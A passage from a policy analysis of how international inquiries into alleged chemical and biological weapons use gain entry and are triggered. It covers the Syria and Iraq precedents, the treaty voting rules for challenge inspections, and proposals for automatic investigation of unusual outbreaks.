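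Three days after the team arrived, a much larger attack killed people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Dozens of governments asked the team to investigate, and the Security Council supported a prompt inquiry the same day. The team already had permission to be in Syria, but to visit Ghouta the UN needed a new understanding with the Syrian government, which it reached on 25 August, and separate arrangements with the other parties to the fighting. These produced a ceasefire of five hours a day for four days.

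The mission then collected rockets and soil containing sarin, a nerve agent, took blood and urine samples from survivors, and conducted more than 50 interviews. It called this "clear and convincing evidence" of a chemical attack, a phrase it did not use for any other incident. It never reached Khan al-Asal, the place Syria had originally asked it to visit, because the area was too dangerous. Environmental samples from there would have been almost useless by September anyway, six months after the Khan al-Asal attack.

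The mission's covering letter lists five places where the mission concluded that someone had used chemical weapons, one more than Jakob and colleagues count. The counts probably differ because the evidence was much weaker outside Ghouta. At Khan al-Asal the mission found the allegation credible but could not independently verify it. In the other three cases it could not link the victims to the alleged attack site.

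### Entry without consent: Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the main example of inspections the Council imposed. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII. The resolution made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also created a special commission, UNSCOM, which could inspect sites it chose as well as those Iraq declared. An embargo on Iraq's oil exports was to remain until it had disarmed. Iraq accepted the resolution three days later, protesting that it had no choice.

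The first inspectors arrived within about six weeks, much sooner than the team that Syria had invited, but Iraq obstructed inspections. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors from approaching lorries that carried nuclear equipment. In September Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up documents it had found.

The biological programme took longest to uncover. Iraq at first denied having one, then admitted only to defensive research. Inspectors visited its main production plant, al-Hakam, but for years they could not disprove Iraq's claim that the plant was for making animal feed. Some of their best evidence came from foreign suppliers, whose records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have used.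 In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later, after the official in charge of its weapons programmes defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

Even with a binding order, an embargo and the right to go anywhere, inspectors waited four years for Iraq to admit to the programme. They eventually learned the truth about it, which refugee interviews and satellite images alone would probably not have revealed. But few governments will ever be in Iraq's position. It had just lost a war, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had voted for the resolution. Their unity did not last, and UNSCOM left for good in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

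### What investigators can learn from outside

An inquiry that cannot enter the country can still collect useful evidence, particularly when victims cross a border. While the Syria team waited for permission, some of its members went to Turkey to investigate an attack at Saraqueb. They watched an autopsy of a woman who had died on the way to a Turkish hospital, and several of her organs showed signs of sarin. This was strong evidence of how she had been poisoned, but without visiting Saraqueb the team could not connect her death to the place or to the objects that a helicopter had reportedly dropped. The team also tried to investigate an attack at Sheik Maqsood from a neighbouring country, but learned nothing.

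Samples that other people bring out of the country may have an uncertain chain of custody. France gave the mission test results showing sarin at Saraqueb, and Russia did the same for Khan al-Asal. The mission could not verify who had handled either set of samples on the way to the laboratory, so it did not rely on them. The 1989 guidelines likewise give most value to samples that the team collected itself and kept in its possession throughout.

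DNA tests can solve part of this problem. After an attack on soldiers at Ashrafiah Sahnaya, the Syrian government gave the mission blood samples that it said doctors had taken on the day of the attack. The samples tested positive for sarin. The mission drew fresh blood from the same soldiers and confirmed that the DNA matched. It could then accept that the earlier samples came from them, but it could not show where or how they had been exposed to sarin.

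All these methods work less well for biological events because germs, unlike sarin, occur in nature. Anthrax bacteria in a refugee's blood could come from an infected cow. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary outbreak, investigators usually need to know where and when people fell ill, who did not get sick, and what diseases the local animals had. Most of that information stays in the host state.

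Genetic sequences are easier to share than blood samples because a laboratory can send them anywhere in minutes. They can show which known strains a germ resembles, and sometimes which part of the world it came from. When cholera broke out in Haiti in 2010, American researchers showed within about two months that the strain closely resembled South Asian ones. But the sequences could not show how it had reached a Haitian river. Investigators in Haiti traced the first cases to the water downstream of a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal. If the country had refused entry, an inquiry might have traced the strain no further than South Asia.

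Satellite images can show construction, unusual security or a site bulldozed after an accident. They reveal little about what people do indoors, and a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. Even outdoor activity is easy to misread. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council images of what he described as Iraqi efforts to hide chemical munitions. Nine days later, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, replied that the movements at one of the sites could just as easily have been routine.

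Sverdlovsk shows how much difference entry can make, even when it comes late. In the 1980s Soviet doctors presented the contaminated-meat explanation to scientists abroad, and many of them, including Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992, with Russia's permission, Meselson led a team to the city. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime, which nobody could have done from outside the country. The map showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. Local pathologists had also hidden tissue samples from the KGB.

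### Planning for a hostile setting

The 1989 guidelines assume that the host government will protect and help the team. The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026) describes a December 2025 meeting of negotiators, planners and investigators who had worked in places such as Syria, Libya and Iraq. They agreed that planners should instead treat a *non-permissive environment*, meaning a hostile, insecure or obstructive setting, as the default for any future investigation under the Secretary-General's mechanism.

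In their experience, agreement from a government's leaders rarely secured full cooperation from officials lower down. They recalled customs officers who held up or confiscated equipment, and deliberate obstruction by people acting for the host. Some missions had faced sniper fire or a risk of kidnapping. Local drivers and interpreters remained in danger after the investigators went home. Because the mechanism cannot compel anyone, a team has to negotiate cooperation at every step and should be prepared to come back with nothing.

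The workshop also discussed a problem specific to biological events, which is that health workers may unintentionally destroy evidence when they disinfect a building or treat its occupants. Interviews can therefore matter as much as samples, but few scientists have the skills to interview frightened witnesses. A government that wants to limit an inquiry can also intimidate witnesses more discreetly than it can seal off a town.

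The participants drew on experience from chemical, conventional and public health missions, and people who have worked in war zones may expect the worst. A country that suspects a neighbour of attacking it might well welcome investigators and give them everything they ask for. Still, it seems sensible to plan for obstruction, because a team that has prepared for it loses little if none occurs.

### Does consent matter more than the trigger?

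Once an investigation has begun, investigators still generally need the host country's agreement to enter. In Syria, the decision to investigate took one day and entry took another 150 days, so a faster decision would have saved almost no time. In 1981, a request from the UN General Assembly was enough to start an inquiry, but the investigators could not enter Laos.

The claim is less convincing for inquiries that never begin. No government has refused entry to the Secretary-General's team in a biological case, because no biological case has got that far. In 2022 Russia's proposed commission failed under the Security Council's voting rule before Ukraine had to decide whether to admit it.

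Opening an inquiry early can also be useful even while the host state still refuses entry. The team could start work in Ghouta five days after the attack only because Ban had set up the mission in March and kept negotiating for months. Delay would have risked losing evidence. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, blood that doctors took from soldiers on the day of the attack tested positive for sarin, but blood that the mission drew from the same soldiers about a month later tested negative.

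The trigger also affects how likely a government is to consent. If an investigation must begin with an accusation, as under Article VI, the accused government may think that admitting the team would make the accusation more credible. A government can more easily admit investigators who have come to find out why people are ill. One that has asked for help has the strongest reason to let them in, though it may still try to control what they look at, as Syria did.

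The need for consent therefore limits what investigators can find out, while the trigger determines whether anyone asks to enter, how soon, and what accusation the request implies. A better trigger would do little to get investigators into a country whose government is determined to refuse. That would require states to accept a duty to admit inspectors before they knew who would be under suspicion. None of the four authorities can now rely on such a duty without a Security Council decision.

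## Voting rules that let an inspection go ahead unless it is stopped

Governments that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to admit inspectors before they knew who would be under suspicion. Any party can demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless other governments vote to stop it.

Under a *stopping vote*, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. Under an *approval vote*, which the Security Council uses, it goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. When governments don't vote because they are undecided, absent or unwilling to offend anyone, they block an inspection that needs approval, but they can let one through if opponents have to collect the votes. Diplomats call the approval vote "green light" and the stopping vote "red light".

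A vote to stop an inspection leaves governments less political discretion than a vote to approve one, but a government still has to request the inspection, so the trigger is not automatic.

### Challenge inspection of chemical weapons

The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A party that suspects another of a violation may request a *challenge inspection* of "any facility or location" in that country. It sends the request at the same time to the Director-General of the OPCW, the Convention's inspectorate, and to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required details and helps the requesting state supply any that are missing. Preparations then begin without a ruling on whether the suspicion is justified.

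The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, must vote to stop it, and they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected take no part in the decision. Because the majority is of all members, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote against it, or nine others if both of the excluded states sit on the Council.

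Finding 31 votes in 12 hours would be hard for any diplomatic body, and harder for the Council because it has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. It would probably find the votes only if almost everyone thought the request absurd.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. By joining the treaty, it consented in advance to the inquiry and to entry, so it must admit them and give them access within the site to establish the relevant facts. It may still protect unrelated secrets and negotiate what the inspectors see by proposing alternatives to full access.

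### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, requires a vote to approve an inspection. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, so it has never entered into force and its inspection rule is untested.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection (CTBTO, 2023). After receiving a request, the Council must decide within 96 hours, and the inspection team should arrive within six days. The accusing and accused states may speak but not vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 governments can block an inspection by abstaining.

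The nuclear test-ban treaty also has a stricter evidence requirement than the chemical treaty. A request must rest on data from the test-ban treaty's global monitoring network, on technical information that governments have lawfully gathered themselves, or on both. The chemical treaty requires only "all appropriate information" behind the concern. One likely reason the test-ban treaty has the more demanding vote, despite its better evidence, is that its inspections are much longer. They can last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more, while a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty lasts 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

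Once the inspectors are at work, the voting rule reverses. They must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples needs a new vote to approve it. A biological treaty could use these rules in the opposite order, letting a short first visit go ahead unless members stopped it and requiring approval for anything longer or more intrusive. That would suit outbreaks better, because the evidence disappears fastest at the start.

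### Five rules in the 2001 draft protocol

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention its own inspectorate. Their working text contained two bracketed options, one letting an investigation go ahead unless a three-quarters majority voted to stop it and the other requiring a three-quarters majority to approve it.

According to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001), many Western delegations wanted a "red light" procedure for investigations of both alleged attacks and suspect facilities, meaning that an investigation would go ahead unless a vote stopped it. This was faster, and an accused state's friends could not block an inquiry by abstaining. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them developing countries, preferred a "green light" procedure, which would raise the political threshold by requiring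 a vote to approve an investigation. They had some reason to be wary, because poorer countries have more difficulty explaining their outbreaks, and few have the satellites or intelligence services to build a case against another country. They could therefore expect to receive more inspections than they requested.

On 30 March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a 210-page compromise. It contained five different voting rules for investigations, which Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, set out:

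| Subject of the request | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons | Requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Outbreak that may be linked to banned activity | Requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Alleged use of biological weapons | Another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
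| Outbreak that may be linked to banned activity | Another state's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour |
| Suspect facility | Any | Needs a simple majority in favour |

The draft made it easiest for governments to get an investigation on their own territory, where host consent was no obstacle. A government that thought the Soviet Union was lying about Sverdlovsk would have needed a vote to approve an investigation. A government that alleged chemical or toxin attacks in Laos could have relied on the weakest of the three stopping votes, at least for the toxins.

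Letting an inspection go ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it favours the request less than it seems to. The majorities are of members "present and voting", so abstentions are not counted. (Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* omits these words and describes the majorities as shares of the whole Council.) Requiring a simple majority to stop an inspection would therefore give the same result as requiring one to approve it, unless the vote was tied or never took place. In those two cases, the inspection would go ahead only under the rule that requires a majority to stop it.

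Because the rules differ by charge, a government may also be tempted to choose the charge with the easiest rule. A government worried about a laboratory could allege an attack nearby, get a field investigation, and then ask to extend it to the laboratory. The draft addressed this by requiring the normal approval vote for the extension.

Even an investigation that went ahead would have faced limits. As Brugger describes the draft, a facility investigation could involve at most 25 people and last 84 hours, and the host would have up to 108 hours after notification to provide access. The host would also have the final say on how much access to give and could refuse to allow sampling.

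The European Union regretted that Tóth's text did not apply the red-light rule to all cases, and China objected to the decision-making rules, among other things. About forty countries nevertheless accepted the text as a basis for completing the negotiations. The United States said almost nothing in the spring session, then rejected the draft in July, arguing that the protocol would not catch violators and would put defence and company secrets at risk. Because the talks required consensus, they collapsed after the US rejection.

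The voting rules were probably not decisive. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, later called the Chemical Weapons Convention "a second albatross" around the neck of the talks, because committed Western delegations had taken it as their model. He also recalled, in the same reflections quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), that a protocol was "never a priority objective" for senior American leaders, which a different majority requirement would hardly have changed.

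### The 2022 vote under each rule

In November 2022, the Security Council rejected Russia's request to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, with 2 votes for, 3 against and 10 abstentions. The same votes would give different results under the other rules. The table treats each vote against as a vote to stop the inquiry, scales the thresholds to a council of 15, and leaves out Russia and the United States where the treaty bars the accuser and the accused from voting.

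| Rule | What it requires in a council of 15 | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 9 for, and no veto | 2 for | Fails |
| Test-ban treaty | 9 for | 1 for | Fails |
| 2001 draft, suspect facility | More for than against | 2 for, 3 against | Fails |
| 2001 draft, use on another state's territory | More than half of votes cast to stop | 3 of 5 | Stopped |
| 2001 draft, outbreak on requester's territory | Two-thirds of votes cast to stop | 3 of 5 | Goes ahead |
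| 2001 draft, use on requester's territory | Three-quarters of votes cast to stop | 3 of 5 | Goes ahead |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 of all 15 members to stop | 2 of 15 | Goes ahead |

Under a rule that lets an inquiry proceed unless a vote stops it, the inquiry Russia sought would have gone ahead if stopping it required more than a simple majority. If a simple majority of votes cast were enough, three governments could have stopped it with ten abstaining. Russia's complaint concerned laboratories, so under the 2001 draft the inquiry would have needed approval and would have failed anyway.

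Governments might have voted differently under another rule. If abstaining had let the inquiry through, firm critics of the charges such as Albania and Ireland might well have voted to stop it. But the chemical rule requires 12 votes to stop an inquiry, and with Russia and the United States excluded and China in favour, only 12 members remained. All 12 would have had to vote against the inquiry, which seems unlikely because Gabon had asked for one the week before.

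### Whether the inquiry would have been worth having

Letting an inspection go ahead unless a vote stops it makes sense only if a request sends professional inspectors under agreed procedures, as it does at the OPCW. The inquiry that Russia proposed would not have met this condition, because a commission of Security Council members would have carried it out.

It is harder to say whether professional inspectors should have gone. Under the chemical treaty, weak evidence like Russia's is a ground for stopping an inspection only if it is so weak that the request is frivolous or abusive. The rule is deliberate, because a government that suspects a hidden programme seldom has proof. But it means inspectors would sometimes investigate charges that most governments do not believe.

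The benefit in this case would have been modest. Russia had already claimed that Ukraine had removed the evidence in an emergency clean-up, so finding nothing would have been consistent with that claim. Inspectors could have established what a laboratory contained on the day they visited and whether its records made sense, which might have persuaded some undecided governments. But Ukraine would have had to protect foreign inspectors during an invasion and reveal details of sensitive buildings to a process Russia had started.

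But one case is a poor basis for choosing a rule. The same rule, letting an inspection go ahead unless a vote stops it, would have allowed one in Russia, which no Security Council procedure is likely to do. That benefit seems to justify an occasional inspection on weak evidence, provided the treaty limits how often a government can demand inspections and how much damage they can do.

### Safeguards against frivolous requests

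The chemical treaty guards against abusive requests mainly by giving the Council 12 hours to stop an inspection and by requiring a review afterwards. Parties must keep requests within the treaty's scope and refrain from unfounded ones. When the final report comes in, the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the state did abuse that right, the Council examines whether it should bear some of the cost.

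The test-ban treaty goes further. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can choose among penalties that include:

- making the requesting state pay for the preparations
- suspending its right to request inspections
- suspending its right to sit on the Council

The 2001 draft also allowed both rights to be suspended. It added a useful rule that a government could not base a request about an outbreak on media reports alone.

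Suspending a government's right to request inspections is probably a better deterrent than charging it for them, because losing that right would hurt rich and poor governments alike. A rich government could decide that embarrassing a rival is worth the cost of an inspection, while a poor one with an honest suspicion might not dare to risk having to pay.

Any penalty for the accuser has to depend on bad faith, not on the inspection's result, because inspectors may find nothing if the accused state hid the evidence or the accuser made a reasonable mistake. The test-ban treaty is consistent with this principle, since a request that merely falls short of 30 votes carries no penalty. Under the treaty's general rule for matters of substance, imposing a penalty would take two-thirds of the Council, or 34 votes. That threshold protects an honest government from a narrow hostile majority, but it would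 also let 18 members block a penalty against an ally that had acted in bad faith.

Other safeguards reduce the harm an unjustified inspection can do. Under all three texts, inspectors should use the least intrusive effective methods, and the host may protect secrets unrelated to the charge. The accuser may ask to send an observer to a chemical or test-ban inspection, but the host can refuse. No country has to accept two test-ban inspections at once. A similar limit would have been useful in 2022, when Russia could have requested a separate inspection of every laboratory it had accused.

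### Why nobody has used challenge inspection

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, so fears that governments would abuse the procedure seem exaggerated, at least for this treaty. A more worrying possibility is that the procedure deters governments that have good reasons to use it.

The prospect of an inspection at short notice may deter some governments from building secret weapons plants, though nobody would see the plants that were never built. Syria is strong evidence that it does not deter every government. Syria joined the Convention in 2013. In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that the new Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such efforts since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The ousted government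 had left the weapons behind and had never declared them, as the state news agency's reporter Hammoud (2026) explains in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. Libya's hidden chemical munitions also came to light only after a change of government, when the new authorities declared them following the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

Fear of failure is a more convincing explanation for why there has never been a challenge inspection. A government that demands one must name a site, which may expose its spies or its satellites' capabilities. If the accused state has moved the material, the inspectors will report that they found nothing, which will make that state look compliant and embarrass the accuser. The embarrassment would be greater for the first challenge inspection because it would attract so much attention.

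Requesting an inspection also risks retaliation, because every party has the same right to request one. A milder exchange in October 2021 suggests how this might happen. Forty-five countries used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and within days Russia sent its own questions to several of them. Governments with large chemical industries or secret defence sites have reason to avoid a similar exchange of inspections.

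Under Article IX, a party can also ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another party, which has 10 days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting party can ask for more, and the Council may call on the Director-General to form a group of experts to examine the available information. If doubts remain after 60 days, the requesting party can seek a special session of all the parties. The treaty encourages governments to try consultation first whenever possible, but they may go straight to a challenge inspection.

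In late 2026, states are still choosing less confrontational options than a challenge inspection, which could begin within days. *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), a report for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes Moscow's repeated accusations that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals and its expectation that OPCW experts will visit in 2027.

Sudan is the clearer test. The Washington Post reported, from videos, documents and messages it had obtained, that the Sudanese authorities had allegedly built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. Challenge inspection is meant for hidden stockpiles, but some parties instead asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, and the OPCW offered it technical help in investigating the reports. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior described these steps on 23 November and also appealed to governments to share what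 they knew, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

Offering help first may be sensible, since Sudan might cooperate and an invited team could learn more than an unwelcome one. But it also gives a guilty government time to move chlorine cylinders, which are easy to explain away because they have many innocent uses. If Sudan refuses or stalls, any other party could demand an inspection, which would go ahead unless 31 members of the Council voted within 12 hours to stop it.

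## Automatic triggers: what they are and which have been proposed

A stopping vote makes an inspection hard to block once a government has asked for one, but no government is known to have asked for a challenge inspection since 1997. With an automatic trigger, governments would agree on a condition in advance, and an investigation would start when that condition was met, without anyone having to request or approve it.

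Six experts met for five weeks in all in 1988 and 1989 to write the guidelines for the Secretary-General's mechanism, and they considered something like an automatic trigger. They reported to the United Nations that they could not separate the need for speed from two questions: how to get governments to promise access, and how to define conditions that would make a visit to the site of an alleged attack "an obligatory consequence of those conditions".

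The experts did not recommend any such conditions. They endorsed the principle that an on-site investigation should follow whenever an evaluation of the reporting state's information shows that one is warranted. This trigger is not automatic, because the Secretary-General must judge whether an investigation is warranted, and the experts set no minimum standard of evidence for that judgement. They could have made the trigger a fact, such as a laboratory's confirmation of a germ foreign to the region. Their appendix includes questions about facts of this kind, but a government that supplies all of them must still wait for the Secretary-General's decision.

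The experts explained their caution by their role and mandate. That is a good reason for not imposing a duty of access on states, but a weaker one for leaving the Secretary-General so much discretion. The Assembly can give him tasks, so it could have required him to open an inquiry whenever certain facts were present, even if a state then refused to let his team in.

### What counts as automatic

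In the strict sense, a trigger is automatic only if it passes three tests:

- Someone set the condition before the event.
- When the condition occurs, an investigation starts, meaning that somebody begins to collect and assess evidence about what happened.
- Nobody has the authority to decide against it.

Somebody still has to check whether the condition has been met, and that can require judgment. An official can check a threshold of 20 deaths by counting, but two honest officials could read the same government report and disagree about whether it is credible. A condition that contains a word such as "credible", "serious" or "warranted" therefore reintroduces political discretion.

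Several existing rules resemble automatic triggers but fail at least one of the tests:

| Rule | Example | What has to happen | What somebody still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Two "yes" answers under the Health Regulations | The host state informs WHO | Whether anyone investigates |
| Alarm that calls a meeting | WHO and the host state disagree for 48 hours about declaring an emergency | WHO consults the Emergency Committee | What to do with the committee's advice |
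| Stopping vote | Challenge inspection of chemical weapons | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object | Whether to request it |
| Deadline on a decision | 24 hours for the Secretary-General | A decision falls due | What the decision is |

A trigger described as "automatic" can still depend on someone's decision. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" automatically after a major global shock, such as a pandemic. He would still have decided whether a shock was big enough, and the platform would have coordinated the response without investigating the cause.

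### Proposals for faster access, 2020 to 2022

COVID-19 prompted several proposals to strengthen WHO. Most of them dealt with host consent or deadlines and left somebody to decide whether to investigate.

On 23 April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for WHO to have powers like those of weapons inspectors. Countries would have to let independent health inspectors investigate new outbreaks as a condition of WHO membership, according to Inquirer News' *Australia's PM wants WHO to have 'weapons inspector' powers* (2020). States would in effect consent to entry when they joined and could not withhold consent later. The proposal would have been a radical change, but it did not set a trigger, because it left open which outbreaks would bring in the inspectors and who would send them.

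Duxbury (2020), in *The World Health Organization as pandemic police?*, asked whether visits would be mandatory, who would take part and which places they could inspect. She also showed that mandatory visits would be unusual, since even in Europe's highly developed human rights system, only one treaty, on preventing torture, requires states to permit visits by independent experts. The committee that makes those visits chooses where to go, so states can accept a duty to allow visits without creating an automatic trigger.

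A membership condition would also be awkward to enforce, since WHO would gain little by losing a member during an outbreak. Few governments took up the idea. KFF's *Australian PM's Proposals To Give WHO Disease Outbreak Investigation Powers*, a summary of press coverage, reported that it had gained limited momentum and that European officials wanted to deal with the pandemic first.

Marion Koopmans, a Dutch virologist, suggested something closer to the strict definition. Just after returning from WHO's mission to Wuhan, she asked of such investigations, "Why don't we do this with every outbreak, as a routine?" AFP's *China mission members urge 'routine' virus origin probes* (2021) reports that she wanted them to be standard so that countries would stop seeing them as a punishment. Under this approach, an outbreak would trigger an investigation without anyone's accusation or approval.

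Koopmans was speaking at an online event, not drafting a rule. Investigating literally "every outbreak" would be unmanageable, since outbreaks with no known cause alone averaged about two a week in 2020–2022. A workable rule would need a threshold, which would be the hardest part to set, and a provision for countries that refuse to admit the team.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response made a more official proposal two months later, in *COVID-19* (2021). WHO's Director-General had set up the panel at the World Health Assembly's request, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired it. The panel wanted the Assembly to empower WHO to investigate pathogens with pandemic potential in any country, with short-notice access to sites and samples, and standing visas for international experts. It also wanted WHO to be able to publish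 information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval.

The panel asked only that WHO be empowered to investigate, so the Director-General could still have declined to do so, for example to avoid a quarrel with a large member state. Its language sounds more automatic where it discusses warnings and the response to them. The panel complained that the alert system was biased towards inaction because officials could act only once the evidence required it, and it wanted them to take precautions unless evidence showed that none were needed. It also wanted each step before and after an alert to be predictable and lead to the next without delay.

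Even this proposal, to let WHO investigate without a country's permission, met significant pushback from many governments when the panel and two other review groups presented their findings in May 2021, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Supporters argued that with this power WHO would not have needed more than a year to get experts to China. They were probably right about the delay, if China had honoured the duty.

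### The American deadlines

In January 2022 the United States proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations. According to *United States Fast Tracks Proposal to Change WHO Rules* (Fletcher, 2022), a government would have 48 hours to tell WHO about a threat its officials had identified, and would have to include any genetic sequences. If WHO then offered to help assess the threat, the government would have another 48 hours to accept.

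If the government did not accept in time, WHO would have had to share what it knew with other governments immediately. Refusal or silence would therefore have had a consequence fixed in advance, which no other official proposal offered. The proposal still fails the strict definition in two ways. First, WHO had to share the information only "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk", so its officials would have had to make a judgement first. Second, the consequence would have been publicity rather than an investigation, because the amendments gave governments an incentive to work with WHO's experts but did not force them to.

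Loyce Pace, the US health official promoting the amendments, said that close to 50 member states had signed on to the approach. That was well short of the two-thirds majority the Assembly would need. According to the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Pandemics and attempts to reform the WHO* (2022), Russia and China were unlikely to agree, and African governments wanted a broader reform that also dealt with inequities between countries. Health Policy Watch's *US 'Hopeful' on Reaching Consensus on Reform of International Health Regulations* reported that by the time the Assembly met in May, only a much narrower resolution had a real chance.

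The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) records that the Assembly considered the American proposal and adopted the narrower text on 28 May 2022. That text mainly halved the time future amendments take to come into force, from 24 months to 12. The 2024 amendments included a weaker form of the disclosure rule, without the 48-hour limit.

### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

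The most developed proposal for outbreaks of unclear origin is the Joint Assessment Mechanism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative first recommended it in 2020, after an exercise with the Munich Security Conference. NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism*, a white paper, gives it the task of establishing "the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak". It would be part of the UN Secretary-General's office and would have two parts:

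- **A small standing team.** Its analysts would continuously combine public health data with other sources, such as satellite images, scientific papers, financial transactions and social media.
- **A roster of inspectors.** They would visit sites once the Secretary-General had activated the mechanism.

WHO would normally investigate first. If the origin remained unclear, the Secretary-General could task the new mechanism with an assessment, either at WHO's request or on his own initiative. No government would have to request an assessment or allege an attack. The new mechanism would therefore be much easier to trigger than his existing one, and it would also cover laboratory accidents, which the existing one does not.

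It is not an automatic trigger, though, because the Secretary-General, in the white paper's words, "will choose to task" the mechanism after an outbreak arises. In a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *OK, but where will the next pandemic come from?*, two of the mechanism's supporters, Angela Kane and Jaime Yassif of NTI, call for clearly defined, evidence-based criteria for moving to it from a WHO inquiry. Those criteria would amount to an automatic trigger if they were precise and bound the Secretary-General. If they only guided him, his position would be much as it is under the 1989 guidelines.

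The promised speed also depends on his decision, because NTI wants the mechanism to be able to launch an assessment within 48 hours of UN authorization. Forming a team and sending it safely into the field would take longer, at least some weeks by the white paper's estimate, and the paper suggests that WHO staff already in the country could do the early work.

The next step would depend on what the analysts found. They would hand a natural outbreak back to WHO. If they found signs of an attack, a member state could use those findings to make an allegation under the Secretary-General's existing mechanism, but if no state was willing to, the outcome would be the same as it is now. For an accident, the Secretary-General would decide what to do based on the circumstances. Any further response to an attack or accident would therefore again be at the discretion of a government or the Secretary-General.

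Inspectors' access is the weakest point, and the white paper lists it as an open question. Korol's *Identifying Outbreak Origins* illustrates the mechanism with a fictional country, Manria, whose secret weapons programme has started a pandemic. Genetic analysis raises suspicion, the Secretary-General mobilizes the mechanism, and inspectors go to the laboratory and discover its purpose. The story does not explain why Manria lets them in. Manria had hacked its neighbour's disease databases to hide the truth, and a government willing to do that would surely refuse to admit inspectors.

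The standing team may be the more valuable part because it would already be at work when an outbreak began. It would need neither a trigger nor anyone's consent to start looking at the evidence available from outside.

The white paper supports its case partly by claiming, wrongly, that no state has ever lodged a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia lodged one in October 2022, and the paper mentions events as late as November 2023. The error matters because the complaint is the best available evidence of how the Security Council handles such requests. The complaint also concerned a kind of case that the new mechanism would not cover. Kane and Yassif (2022), in *Closing the gap*, cite Russia's claims about Ukraine as a reason to guard better against biological risks, but those claims were about the development of weapons, and there was no unusual outbreak to assess.

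The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What would prompt an investigation | Who would decide | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2020 | A new outbreak, not further defined | Not specified | No |
| Koopmans, 2021 | Any outbreak | Nobody | Yes in spirit, but never drafted |
| Independent Panel, 2021 | A pathogen with pandemic potential | WHO | No |
| United States, 2022 | Nothing; refusing help would lead to disclosure | WHO | No |
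| Joint Assessment Mechanism | An unusual outbreak of unclear origin | UN Secretary-General | No |

### Nothing automatic since 2024

No proposal since the start of 2024 appears to be automatic in the strict sense. That includes the 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations, the Pandemic Agreement, WHO's framework for origin studies and the draft report of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group.

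Experts on outbreak origins have also proposed improvements other than automatic triggers. In *Origins of COVID-19*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Koblentz (2024) highlighted better disease surveillance and better management of laboratory risks. Both would help investigators find an origin once an investigation had begun. Governments have therefore never had to vote on a true automatic trigger for biological events, and any forecast of its prospects is a guess.

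### Air accidents

Automatic rules work in other fields, and civil aviation is the oldest good example. The 1944 Chicago Convention (Article 26 and Annex 13) requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open an investigation. Annex 13 defines an accident mainly by its results: a death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or a missing aircraft. The investigation requires neither a vote by an international body nor an allegation of fault.

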